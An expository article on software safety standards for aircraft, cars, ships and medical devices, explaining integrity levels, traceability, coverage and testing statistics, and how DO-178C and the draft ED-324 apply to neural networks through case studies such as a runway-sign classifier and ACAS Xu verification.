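# Safety standards for aircraft, ship, medical-device and car software, and how they apply to machine learning

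## What safety standards ask of software, and what changes when it is learned

Safety standards for software set out the work a manufacturer must do, and the evidence it must produce, before software may control something that could injure or kill people. Airliner makers follow DO-178C, carmakers follow ISO 26262, and medical-device makers follow IEC 62304. Ships come under the rules of classification societies, which are private bodies that survey and certify vessels. These documents differ in vocabulary and strictness, but all were developed for software that people write by hand from written requirements. Some products now contain software whose behaviour comes from training on data, and engineers and regulators are working out how much of the established method applies to it. The aim for both kinds of software is assurance, meaning the evidence and reasoning that justify confidence that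 a system is safe enough for a stated use.

### Hazard, risk and two kinds of failure

A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as a moving robot arm or a tank of toxic liquid. Risk combines the probability of the harm with its severity. Both definitions come from ISO/IEC Guide 51, and the Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET), a British professional body, adopts them in its guidance, *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024). The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC, 2022) defines functional safety as the part of overall safety that depends on equipment operating correctly in response to its inputs. For example, a sensor that cuts a robot's power when somebody opens the gate in its fence falls under functional safety, because it protects people only if it works correctly. The fence itself does not, because it is a passive barrier.

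Such equipment can fail at random, when a part wears out or breaks unpredictably. Engineers have long records of how often relays and chips fail this way, and they can fit a spare. A systematic failure comes from a mistake someone made in the specification, design or data, and it happens whenever circumstances trigger that mistake. Triggers listed in the ILO Encyclopaedia include a particular combination of inputs, an environmental condition and an operator's wrong data entry.

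Software failures are all systematic, because a program does not wear out. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, two NASA engineers, Butler and Finelli (1993), pointed out that a program's faults are present from its first day to its last. Replacing the computer does not remove a fault in the program, and two identical computers running it side by side will make the same mistake at the same moment. Designers also cannot easily add a margin of safety, as they do when they make a beam twice as strong as its load requires. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) explain that this is because a small change in input can greatly change a program's output. Programs therefore fail on specific combinations of events that are hard to foresee, whereas a beam fails under too much of a stress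 that engineers can measure.

### IEC 61508 and the integrity level

The general industrial model for dealing with both kinds of failure is IEC 61508, a standard for electrical, electronic and programmable safety equipment. It first appeared in 1998, and the current second edition is IEC (2010). The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected date for a third. Standards for machinery, the process industries and nuclear plants are based on IEC 61508, and ISO 26262 adapts it for road vehicles. Aviation has its own documents, which use similar reasoning.

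IEC 61508 is built around the Safety Integrity Level, or SIL, which runs from 1 to 4. An integrity level is a grade that depends on how bad a failure could be and determines how rigorous development must be. Cars have ASILs, aircraft have development assurance levels, and medical software classes and ship system categories do a similar job. Each SIL corresponds to a band of failure rates. For a function that runs continuously, SIL 1 permits fewer than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, and SIL 4 fewer than one in 100 million. For a function that acts only when called upon, such as the emergency shutdown of a chemical plant, the limit at SIL 4 is one failure in 10,000 demands.

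The level belongs to the whole safety function, from sensor to actuator. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) explains that software inherits the level from the function because software alone cannot open a relief valve. If engineers cannot cleanly separate the part of a program that serves the function from the rest, the whole program inherits the level.

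### From hazard to code

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, set out the traditional steps for developing a critical system, using an aircraft autopilot as their example. Engineers first describe the environment, which includes the aircraft and its aerodynamics, the weather, the sensors and their failure rates, and the pilots. They then write system requirements, which specify what the autopilot must do but not how. For instance, in altitude-hold mode it must keep the aircraft within some range of the chosen height.

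The next step is hazard analysis. A team examines each function for ways it could cause harm, usually using guide words such as "none", "too much", "too late" and "opposite". For altitude hold, the team soon identifies the hazard of the autopilot pitching the nose down without a command. From each hazard the team derives a safety requirement, which limits what the system may do or how often it may fail. In civil aviation, one such requirement is that no single fault may cause a catastrophe. The severity of the hazard also determines the integrity level, which sets how rigorous all the later steps must be.

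The team must then validate the requirements, which means checking that together they remove or reduce every hazard. The team tends to repeat this process because remedies introduce hazards of their own. For example, if it adds a fire-suppression system to the electronics bay, it then has to consider what happens if that system fails.

Once the requirements are settled, designers specify how the system will work, and programmers turn the specification into code. At each stage they record links between every requirement and the design, code and tests for it. This practice, called traceability, lets an auditor trace a requirement to the lines of code that implement it, or a line of code back to the requirement it serves.

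Verification establishes that the specification and the code satisfy the safety requirements. In aviation it consists mainly of code reviews, testing and static analysis, which inspects code automatically without running it. At higher levels, the verifiers must be more independent of the developers. Testers also measure structural coverage, the share of the code's statements and decisions that the tests exercise. A gap in coverage points to a missing test or to code that no requirement calls for.

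Change control keeps all this valid after the first release. IEC 61508 requires engineers to do an impact analysis before they modify the software, to work out what the change could affect and which earlier steps they must repeat. According to Genorma's catalogue entry for the software part of the standard, *IEC 61508-3 ED3*, the draft third edition adds explicit requirements on regression testing, which means rerunning old tests on new versions.

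Bloomfield and Rushby say that verification has an excellent record, and they know of no accident to a modern aircraft caused by a failure at that step. They trace the failures that do occur to requirements and the analysis behind them. Their main example is the pair of Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in which a flight-control function called MCAS pushed the nose down because of readings from one faulty sensor. The developers had not dealt with the likelihood and consequences of that single fault, so the function was dangerous even if the code implemented its requirements correctly.

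### Process, goals and safety cases

A process-based standard prescribes activities. For software, IEC 61508 is largely process-based, with tables of techniques that it recommends, or highly recommends, at each SIL. Ladkin and Littlewood find it odd that each SIL comes with a failure rate, yet a developer who has used the listed techniques need not demonstrate that the software achieves that rate. DO-178C states explicitly that developing software to a given level does not assign it a failure rate.

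The weakness of the approach is that nobody knows quite how dependable the techniques make software. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, thought graded good practice a reasonable way to get good results but found little hard evidence of its effect. They called it astonishing that users of IEC 61508 still could not agree on how much dependability a developer may claim for following it.

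A goal-based standard states what the developer must achieve but not how. This suits new technology, which has no agreed list of techniques, and it relies more on the reviewer's judgement. Developers commonly use a safety case to show that they meet the standard. *The Safety of Autonomy* (McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific application in a specific operating environment. The top claim might be that a robot will not strike anyone in its cell. Smaller claims about the sensor, the software and the brakes support it, and test reports and analyses support those.

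Safety cases have a known weakness too, because the people who write them want them to succeed. Bloomfield and Rushby name complacency and confirmation bias as the chief dangers, and advise developers to write doubts into the argument and refute each one. In practice, developers combine the approaches, often using a record of compliance with a process standard as evidence in a safety case.

### Why testing alone is not enough

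It might seem simpler to skip the process and test the finished product for long enough. The obstacle is arithmetic. Suppose that software fails at a constant rate of *p* per hour. The probability that it runs for *t* hours without failing is then e^(−*pt*). A tester who wants 95% confidence that the true rate is below *p* needs a failure-free run so long that software failing at rate *p* would survive it only 5% of the time:

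e^(−*pt*) = 0.05, so *t* = −ln(0.05)/*p* ≈ 3/*p*

For 99% confidence, the figure is about 4.6/*p*. The best-known target in civil aviation is fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failure conditions per hour. Demonstrating this at 95% confidence would take 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 342,000 years for one copy and 342 years for a thousand copies running at once.

Littlewood and Strigini calculated that a critical system that just meets the target would still have about a one-in-ten chance of failing at least once across a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. An airliner has many critical systems, so a target this strict is not absurd.

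*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) reproduces the corresponding table from IEC 61508. The hours in that table match the strict end of each band, and the years in the last column are the hours divided by the number of hours in a year.

| SIL | Dangerous failures per hour | Failure-free hours for 95% confidence | Years for one copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 3 million | 342 |
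| 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 30 million | 3,420 |
| 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 300 million | 34,200 |
| 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 3 billion | 342,000 |

Butler and Finelli reached a similar result in a different way. They calculated that if software had a 10⁻⁹ probability of failing during a ten-hour flight, a tester would wait an average of 1.14 million years to observe one failure with a single test copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

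The two 1993 papers examine several shortcuts. One is to test, repair and test again, so that reliability grows. This growth slows as testing continues, because testing finds the frequent faults first and leaves the rare ones. In Littlewood and Strigini's data from a command-and-control system, total running time rose nearly twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the estimated time to the next failure rose less than fourfold.

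Another is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and take a vote among the versions' outputs. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson with 27 versions and a million inputs, in which versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. A developer's good record is not enough evidence either. If a method has succeeded on all *n* past projects, and there is no other reason to trust it, Littlewood and Strigini's formula puts the chance of success on the next project at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), which is about 92% after ten projects.

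The 3/*p* rule also rests on strict assumptions. Each stretch of operation must be independent of the others, with the same chance of failure. The inputs during the test must have the same distribution as the inputs in service, and the testers must notice every failure. Ladkin and Littlewood describe software whose developer assured the assessors that it did not depend on GPS. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the software soon stopped working as intended. Any change to the program restarts the count of hours, unless the engineers can show that the earlier hours still apply.

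Daniels and Tudor reject the statistics altogether. They observe that a program that mishandles 29 February can run for 35,040 hours from 1 March 2016 without an error and then fail the next day. A 2016 paper by Ladkin and Littlewood, which they quote, takes the opposing view that a program does fail systematically, but that nobody can be certain when it will receive an input that makes it fail. Littlewood and Strigini had argued in 2011 that probability is the most natural way to argue about uncertainty. The dispute matters less here because neither side believes that a feasible amount of testing can establish 10⁻⁹, so much of the argument has to rest on evidence from requirements, reviews and traceable code.

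### What a learned component is

A learned component is a part of a system whose behaviour comes from training on data instead of from hand-written rules. One example is a camera system above a factory robot that must stop the arm when a person enters the cell. Its developers collect many thousands of images, and people label each one "person" or "no person". The developers choose a neural network, a mathematical function with perhaps millions of adjustable numbers called weights. During training, a program repeatedly compares the network's output with the label for each image and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. The developers then measure the error rate on test images kept out of training.

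In most safety applications the developers freeze the weights at this point, so the installed component gives the same output for the same input, like any other program. This is called offline learning. With online learning, the weights keep changing in service, so the component in use comes to differ from the one the engineers tested.

McDermid and colleagues argue that established safety engineering still applies but needs supplements. For example, designers must still search for single points of failure, whether or not one of them is a neural network. But IET finds that the detailed processes in the sector standards do not address such components and have deterred their use in the past. ISO and IEC published a first joint technical report on the subject, ISO/IEC TR 5469, in January 2024.

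### The links that training strains

The first difficulty is specification. "Detect any person in the cell" is a clear purpose, but nobody can refine it into the rules about pixels that a programmer would need. The training examples define a person instead. If none of the images shows someone crouching, the working definition leaves out people who crouch, although no one decided that it should. Developers can write measurable requirements for the network, such as a maximum rate of missed detections. They can also define the system's operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which it is designed to work, such as a given light level, a given camera height and no steam. But McDermid and colleagues consider it unrealistic to assume that an autonomous system will always stay inside its domain, so its designers also have to plan for safe behaviour outside it.

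Learned software is only partly traceable. An auditor can trace the requirement to the images, labels and training program, and check that the developers kept each under version control, but cannot trace it to the model's individual weights. No particular group of weights implements "person crouching" in the way that a block of code implements a timeout, and an auditor cannot tell which requirement a given weight serves.

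Structural coverage is easy to achieve for a neural network but means very little. The code is mostly the same multiplications and additions, repeated for every image, so a single image can exercise nearly all of it. The network's decisions depend on its weights, which structural coverage does not measure. Bloomfield and Rushby argue more generally that verification depends on understanding how an implementation works in every circumstance, which is seldom feasible for learned behaviour. The alternative is to test from outside, using random trials and deliberate attempts to provoke errors, but they judge that such methods give very low confidence. Training thus weakens verification, which has the best record of any step in aviation, and does nothing to fix flawed requirements, which have been the source of the accidents.

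So the evidence shifts towards generalisation, meaning how well a trained model performs on data it was not trained on. Suppose the camera network misses nobody in 3,000 new images of people, each an independent sample of real conditions. By the 3/*p* rule, the developers can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than one person in 1,000. That is a respectable result for an image classifier, but far short of what critical software needs. For a flight-control program that receives ten inputs a second, Butler and Finelli calculated a permitted failure probability of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input. Successive camera frames also resemble each other, so a person missed in one frame may well be missed in the next, and a thousand frames from one afternoon provide much less evidence than a thousand independent trials.

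Even the one-in-1,000 figure holds only while conditions stay the same. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained and tested on and the data it receives in use, and IET lists it among the failure types that a hazard analysis should consider. For example, the factory might issue new overalls in the same grey as the floor. The component would not have changed or broken, but its measured error rate would no longer apply. One defence is a runtime monitor, a separate and simpler component that checks the system during operation and switches to a safe fallback when a limit is crossed. This works well where checking a decision is easier than making it, as with a pressure limit. It is harder to check whether an image contains a person, unless the designers add another kind of sensor.

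Change control was designed for edits that engineers can locate. A programmer who corrects a timeout knows which lines changed, and the impact analysis can start there. If a neural network that detects people in camera images misses those in grey overalls, the developers add such images and retrain it, which may change every weight. The new version may detect the people the old one missed but fail on images the old one handled correctly. The engineers therefore have to repeat the whole evaluation, and they can't count the old version's failure-free hours towards the new one.

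## Aircraft: neural networks judged by the existing software standard, DO-178C

Makers of civil aircraft develop safety-critical software under three linked documents. ARP4754 covers the development of an aircraft and its systems, ARP4761 describes methods for assessing their safety, and DO-178C covers the software. SAE International, an engineering society, publishes the ARP documents, and RTCA, a US standards body, publishes DO-178C. EUROCAE, RTCA's European counterpart, issues equivalents under its own numbers. DO-178C dates from 2011. *Towards certifiable AI in aviation* (2024) finds that neither DO-178C nor ARP4754B, the 2023 edition of ARP4754, fully covers systems that use AI.

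### From failure to assurance level

Under ARP4754, engineers first list the functions of the aircraft. For each function, they use the methods in ARP4761 to work out what would happen if it stopped or gave a wrong output, and grade the worst effect from "catastrophic", which usually means losing the aircraft, down to "no safety effect". This grade determines the Design Assurance Level (DAL), which runs from A to E. They then divide the function between hardware and software, and give the software team its requirements and level.

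From that point the software team follows DO-178C. If the team adds a requirement that no higher requirement calls for, perhaps because of a quirk of the processor, it must report this "derived" requirement to the safety assessors in case it creates a new hazard. The finished software goes back to the system engineers, who test it with the rest of the system and complete the safety assessment.

DO-178C consists mainly of objectives, which are results the developer must demonstrate, such as "high-level requirements are accurate and consistent". Higher levels have more objectives, and someone other than the author must check more of them.

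| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Needing an independent check | Structural coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 30 | Statements, decisions and MC/DC |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 18 | Statements and decisions |
| C | Major | 62 | 5 | Statements |
| D | Minor | 26 | 2 | None |
| E | None | 0 | 0 | None |

After Level D, the largest increase in the number of objectives comes at Level C. Level D deals mostly with what the software must do and whether it does it. From Level C upwards, the developer must also produce evidence about the detailed design and the code, which is difficult for neural networks.

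The same network can be at different levels, depending on its use. *Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems*, by Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, describes a hypothetical camera system that recognises airport signs while an aircraft taxis. If it only reads the signs aloud to a pilot who can also see them, it is at Level D. If it warns the crew about a "do not enter" sign and then applies the brakes, it is at Level C. If it guides an aircraft with no pilot, it is at Level B or A.

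### Traceability and structural coverage

In DO-178C, high-level requirements specify what the software must do, and low-level requirements are detailed enough for a programmer to write code directly from them. From Level C upwards, developers must trace each low-level requirement to the high-level requirement above it and to the code that implements it.

Structural coverage comes in three grades, each stricter than the last. Statement coverage requires every statement to run at least once. Decision coverage requires every decision to come out both true and false. Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) also requires the tests to show that each condition within a decision can change the outcome by itself.

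Suppose that a program deploys the thrust reversers when the wheels are on the ground (A) and either the pilot (B) or an automatic system (C) requests it. Four tests are enough for MC/DC, out of eight possible combinations:

| Test | A | B | C | Reversers deploy | What the test shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | true | false | yes | |
| 2 | false | true | false | no | Compared with test 1, A matters |
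| 3 | true | false | false | no | Compared with test 1, B matters |
| 4 | true | false | true | yes | Compared with test 3, C matters |

If a programmer had left out the check on the wheels, test 2 would fail.

For a neural network, however, even full MC/DC provides very little evidence. Consider a tiny network with one input and two hidden units, whose outputs it adds together:

y = max(0, x) + max(0, −x)

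This computes the absolute value of x. The code uses one shared routine for max, which returns its input if positive and zero otherwise. A tester tries x = 1. The first call to the routine receives 1 and the second receives −1, so the routine's only decision evaluates to both true and false. This one test runs every statement and, because the decision contains a single condition, also achieves MC/DC. The output, 1, is correct.

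Suppose training had set the second weight to −0.1 instead of −1. With x = 1 the network still gives 1, and the coverage is still complete. But with x = −1 it gives 0.1 instead of 1.

If a programmer had written "if x is at least zero, return x, otherwise return −x", the test x = 1 would not have run the second branch. The coverage tool would have flagged that branch, and the tester would have tried a negative number. In the network, the mistake is in a weight, so the tool flags nothing. Any tester who read this requirement would try a negative number anyway, but a tester cannot tell from a requirement to detect runway signs which images a network is likely to fail on.

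Large networks behave in the same way. Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022), in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, cite an experiment in which one randomly chosen input covered 100% of a network's code. Researchers have proposed measuring how many of a network's units the tests activate. Such a measure would have helped in the example above, because x = 1 leaves the second unit at zero. Dmitriev and colleagues think these measures need further study before anyone can assign them to assurance levels.

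### The 2021 gap analysis and the case for low-criticality uses

SAE and EUROCAE formed a joint committee in 2019 to work out what a standard for machine learning would need. The committee began with a gap analysis, *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), which SAE International issued as AIR6988 and EUROCAE as ER-022. It compares the existing software, hardware and system standards with the way engineers develop learned components. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer summarise six concerns and report the analysis's conclusion that traditional assurance methods are not sufficient on their own. The committee then drafted a new standard, ED-324 / ARP6983.

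In a reply first presented the same year, Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel argue that a learned component at Level D can meet every applicable objective of the existing standards if its developers freeze the weights before it enters service.

The broadest concern is that the existing standards do not address specifications that consist of data, or designs whose performance is probabilistic. Dmitriev and colleagues answer that ordinary methods can satisfy ARP4754's objectives, because these treat each component as a black box. Ordinary methods can also handle planning, version control and quality assurance, although large image collections may need special tools.

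Another concern is that developing software from data disrupts requirements, traceability and the explicit description of a design. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) contrasts conventional design, done "by humans for humans", with a low-level design that a machine produces and that nobody can trace directly to a function. Dmitriev and colleagues propose that developers write the component's high-level requirements as text and treat the trained network itself as the low-level requirements. This follows DO-331, a supplement to DO-178C that allows a design model to serve as low-level requirements. Level D has no objectives for low-level requirements, so under this proposal developers at that level would not have to trace the weights. Collins Aerospace (2023), an avionics maker, goes further and calls the traceability objectives irrelevant, because even the lines of code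 do not represent design choices that trace back to specific requirements.

Dmitriev and colleagues also considered treating the weights as a configuration file, which DO-178C permits for simple tables of settings. They rejected this because the developer would have to verify all the behaviour the file produces, which they consider impossible for a large network.

Another question in the gap analysis is whether the training data are complete, correct and representative. DO-178C has no objective on this, so answering it requires work beyond the standard. In their later case study, Dmitriev and colleagues treated the training images as requirements and reviewed them as such.

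The answer to the concern about unintended behaviour is weaker. Structural coverage is the usual defence, but Level D does not require it. That leaves testing against the requirements, including tests with abnormal inputs. Hand-written code at Level D is treated the same way, but a person wrote that code and could reread it.

On explainability, no Level D objective requires anyone to understand how the software reaches its output. The last concern is that a component with a known error rate introduces uncertainty into the conventional systems around it. At Level D, the system requirements can state an acceptable error rate, and the safety assessment has already established that an error would have only minor effects. The reply therefore leaves the concerns largely unsolved, and works because Level D requires little evidence about how any program works internally.

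### The runway-sign classifier at Level D

In their case study, Dmitriev and colleagues applied this argument to the version that reads signs aloud. They required the system to recognise signs less than 75 metres away, in normal light and clear visibility, with a precision of at least 95%. They chose these figures arbitrarily because the case study was not part of a real aircraft project. The network, a compact object detector called YOLOv2, drew a box around each sign and classified it as mandatory or informational. Ordinary character-recognition software would then read the text.

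The researchers found no public collection of airport-sign images, so they used the flight simulator FlightGear to generate 500 images at four airports. They used 55% of these for training, 15% for validation and 30% for testing, and added about 50 real frames from videos such as YouTube cockpit footage. A detection counted as correct if the class was right and the box overlapped the true box by more than half. Average precision exceeded 99% on the combined real and synthetic test images.

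Dmitriev and colleagues list 11 development and verification objectives at Level D. They kept those on writing, reviewing and testing high-level requirements, but extended "requirements" to include the training images. Reviewers therefore checked the images for accuracy, consistency and agreement with the written text. The researchers sorted the test images into folders named after the requirement each one tested, to show that the tests covered the requirements. They left out three objectives, on software architecture, loading the code onto the aircraft's computer and compatibility with that computer, on the grounds that these are no different for a network. They ran the tests on a PC and did no formal safety assessment. In *Machine-Learning for Safety Critical Airborne Applications*, Schumann describes all the objectives as "satisfied or justified".

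The case study shows that the paperwork is feasible, but it gives only limited evidence of how well the network works. The researchers define precision as the number of correct detections divided by the number of signs present. Machine-learning engineers usually call this recall, and false alarms do not lower it. Even if the network had made no mistakes on 50 independent real frames, the 3/*p* rule would only put its miss rate below about 6%, so those frames alone could not establish the required 95%. The researchers also used failures on the test images to decide what to correct before retraining, which is sensible engineering but makes the final score a less independent measure of generalisation.

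A commercial project has since tested the low-criticality argument with a regulator. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe a Collins Aerospace function that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot, using a small neural network in place of an algorithm that needs much more computation. Collins chose a Level D function to limit the risk while it and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) worked out what evidence a network needs. Collins submitted a description of the network and its operational design domain, the training data and process, and the test results. The FAA then approved an issue paper, a document that records how a developer will show compliance on a novel point. The approval covers only the method of compliance, which a product still has to follow successfully.

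### Two networks for Level C

At Level C, DO-178C adds objectives for low-level requirements, which apply to the trained network because it serves as those requirements. Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022) proposed meeting these objectives through a combination of system architecture and extra verification in *Towards Design Assurance Level C for Machine-Learning Airborne Applications*. Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues (2023) then built the system, as described in *Runway Sign Classifier*.

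They added a second network, Faster R-CNN, and made it as different as they could from YOLOv2. A different person developed it, in Python instead of MATLAB, and trained it on images from another simulator, X-Plane. The requirements also call for different hardware. A conventional program, the safety monitor, compares the two outputs. If both networks output the same class of sign and their boxes are close enough together, the monitor passes on YOLOv2's output. Otherwise it marks the output as invalid. The researchers argue that with this arrangement each network needs to meet only Level D, while the system as a whole meets Level C.

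The monitor compares boxes by dividing the area they share by the total area they cover. On the FlightGear test images, this ratio averaged 0.66. The researchers set the threshold at 0.32 so that the system would stay available more than 95% of the time. This threshold is lenient enough that two boxes of equal size can be offset by half their width and still pass, although neither would count as a correct detection of the other under the Level D test.

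Dmitriev and colleagues then went through 23 objectives from DO-178C and DO-331 that apply at Level C but not at Level D. They set aside those on planning and source code, where a network makes little difference. They report meeting 14 directly, by reviewing the written requirements and testing the trained networks. Three of these come from DO-331 and concern the test cases, procedures and results used to check a model. For four objectives on testing the final executable code, they tested the trained model instead.

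They justified the other five by the architecture. Their own table, however, shows only four that rest on it:

- identifying derived low-level requirements
- tracing low-level requirements to high-level requirements
- covering low-level requirements with tests
- achieving statement coverage

The fifth concerns how parts of the software pass data and control to each other, and they left it out because conventional methods can handle it. The architecture thus replaces the traceability and coverage evidence that cannot be produced for a network.

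The researchers also added checks on the data. Written data requirements specify the airports, weather, times of day, distances and camera positions that the images must include. A tool links each image to the requirements it meets, so a reviewer can see, for instance, that 48 of the 552 images show snow. The method depends on the data requirements being right. In this case, the data requirements cover distances of 10 to 16 metres, but the system requirements, which the researchers carried over unchanged, call for recognising signs up to 75 metres away.

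The case for Level C depends on the two networks rarely making the same mistake. The researchers measured how closely the boxes agree, but not how often both networks miss the same sign. Separate teams and tools make shared mistakes less likely but do not rule them out, as Knight and Leveson found with their 27 hand-written programs. For example, both sets of images come from simulators, so both networks could be poor at handling something that simulators draw badly, such as glare on a wet sign.

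Even when the monitor works as intended, the crew gets no warning and the aircraft does not brake if the networks disagree about a "do not enter" sign. That may be acceptable while a pilot is watching for signs, but it would not be for the pilotless version, which the researchers left for future work. Regulators also may not accept the reduction from C to D. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, neither the FAA nor EASA, the European Union's aviation regulator, has so far lowered the assurance required of a learned component just because it is part of a larger system.

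### ACAS Xu and formal proof

Mathematical proof is another possible substitute for coverage, because it can deal with every input in a region at once. The best-known example is a research prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. According to *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), the system's developers had calculated the best advice for each type of encounter and stored it in a lookup table. The table needed over 2 gigabytes of memory, which was a concern for certified avionics. Engineers therefore trained 45 small neural networks to reproduce the table, and together these take up less than 3 megabytes.

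Each network has five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), the angle to it, its heading and the speeds of both aircraft. The system chooses one of the 45 networks based on its previous advice and the time left until the aircraft lose vertical separation. The network scores five possible pieces of advice ("clear of conflict" and weak or strong turns to the left or right), and the system gives the advice with the lowest score.

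Earlier certification work on the system included tests in 1.5 million simulated encounters. A table has a finite number of entries, but a network produces an output for every point in a continuous range of inputs, and simulations can test only a sample of those points.

Each network contains 300 hidden units that compute max(0, v), as in the coverage example. If an engineer knew which units had a positive input, the network would reduce to linear equations, which the simplex method can solve. But 300 units have 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, far too many to try.

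Reluplex, a program by Katz and colleagues, avoids most of them. The user states a property and the program searches for an input that violates it. It treats the input and output of each unit as separate variables, allows them to be inconsistent temporarily, and repairs the inconsistencies as it goes. It splits the problem into two cases, one for each side of zero, only after it has had to repair the same unit five times. Splitting on about a tenth of the units was often enough to determine the state of all the others. If every case ends in a contradiction, the property holds throughout the region. Otherwise, the program produces an input that violates it.

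On eight simple test properties, Reluplex found every solution in 93 seconds or less. The best of five general-purpose solvers managed three of the eight within a four-hour limit. The realistic properties took much longer:

| Property | Networks | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distant and much slower intruder: the "clear of conflict" score stays below a threshold | 45 | Proved for 41, timed out on 4 | 110 hours |
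| Similar conditions: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | Proved for 1, false for 35 | 23 hours |
| Intruder directly ahead: never "clear of conflict" (two versions) | 42 each | Proved for all | 8 and 3.5 hours |
| Intruder near and approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5 hours |
| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | Timed out | |
| Large vertical separation after "weak left": only "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 | False | 11 hours |
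| Three further checks for consistent advice in one region | 1 each | Proved | 50, 28 and 5.5 hours |

The failure after "weak left" was a real disagreement between the network and the original table. It had already appeared in simulations, and the developers planned to correct it by retraining. The property that was false for 35 networks failed because the networks tend to repeat their previous advice, even when the intruder is far away. The developers decided that this behavior was acceptable, so the property was unnecessary.

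### What formal proof leaves open

Engineers still have to decide which properties to prove, so a proof does not protect against hazards they overlooked. Even when they prove that a network gives the intended advice, an aircraft following that advice could still collide with another, depending on how both move afterwards. Katz and colleagues suggest combining their method with a separate analysis of this motion.

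The proofs could also be wrong because Reluplex uses floating-point arithmetic, which rounds numbers, and small errors can build up over thousands of steps. The program measures the error and recalculates when it grows too large, but Katz and colleagues acknowledge that this does not guarantee a correct result. This matters for certification because DO-333, the supplement to DO-178C on formal methods, requires developers to justify that their method never reports a false property as true.

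Later tools are much faster. Marabou succeeded Reluplex. Another tool, alpha-beta-CROWN, has won the annual competition for such programs several times, and uses graphics processors to calculate bounds on many units at once. The best competition entries can now prove or disprove each standard ACAS Xu property in under two minutes, and can handle some image networks with millions of weights. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) is a framework for applying the Reluplex approach to convolutional networks, the type that includes YOLOv2.

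Even with fast tools, engineers must still state the property to be proved. ACAS Xu has five inputs with a physical meaning, so an engineer can write "intruder directly ahead" as a range of angles and distances. The sign classifier takes a 128 × 128 colour image, which gives it 49,152 inputs, and nobody can define a runway sign as a range of pixel values. For image networks, the tools therefore mostly prove local robustness, meaning that no change below a set size to one image alters the network's answer. Katz and colleagues proved the same kind of robustness for ACAS Xu at several sample points, and the slowest of those proofs took four hours. The answer for the original image may still be wrong, and the proof does not extend to a different sign or airport. Developers therefore still have to estimate the error rate from test images.

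## Aircraft: the new rules being written for machine learning

Dmitriev and colleagues were able to fit a neural network into DO-178C at Level D because that level requires little evidence about how a program works internally. For more critical uses, regulators and manufacturers have yet to agree on what should replace traceability and structural coverage. The SAE and EUROCAE committee is still drafting its standard for this purpose, ED-324 / ARP6983. EASA is writing European regulations, and the FAA is gathering experience from individual projects before it issues general rules.

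### ED-324 and the ML constituent

The committee leaves ARP4754, DO-178C and DO-254 (the standard for electronic hardware) unchanged. It adds a layer for machine learning between the system and the software or hardware. Bezzecchi and colleagues compare this approach with DO-297, which added a similar layer for aircraft computers that run several functions at once.

Within this layer, developers must assure an "ML constituent", which SAE International and EUROCAE define as one or more models plus the data processing needed to run them, treated as a single entity. For a camera system that finds a runway, the constituent would include the neural network, the code that crops and rescales each image, and the code that turns the network's output into runway coordinates. It makes sense to assess these together because a mistake in one part can cause errors in the others. If the aircraft's software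 rescales images differently from the training software, even a good network will receive images unlike any it was trained on.

A constituent can contain several items of software and hardware, or it can be part of one item, such as a small network inside a larger conventional program. System engineers give it requirements and an assurance level, as they would for any other component.

The draft also has to deal with expected errors, because a network with a permitted miss rate of 1% will miss some runways even when it meets every requirement. Like Dmitriev and colleagues, the committee writes the acceptable error rate into the requirements. A model that meets its thresholds then counts as correct and can be approved, which makes approval a yes-or-no decision again. But the safety argument now depends on the threshold being right and on the measured error rate holding in service.

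### Why the first issue stops at Level C

The first issue of ED-324 covers only supervised learning, in which every training example comes with the correct answer, and only models whose weights stay fixed in service. It applies to crewed and uncrewed aircraft and to air traffic systems on the ground. It leaves out information security and human factors, and the committee is preparing separate reports on both.

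The standard covers nothing above Level C. Developers must still assess the function's hazards first, and they cannot use the standard if the result is Level B or A. SAE International and EUROCAE say the cap protects against the uncertainties of a new technology. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the committee, which includes regulators, has not agreed on guidance for Levels A and B. EASA has set the same limit for its first approvals because there is little operational experience with machine learning and no accepted assurance technique for the most critical uses. The cap could therefore rise with more experience.

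Dmitriev and colleagues paired two networks to get from Level D to Level C. Developers cannot easily use this method to get around the restriction, because neither regulator has yet accepted that kind of reduction.

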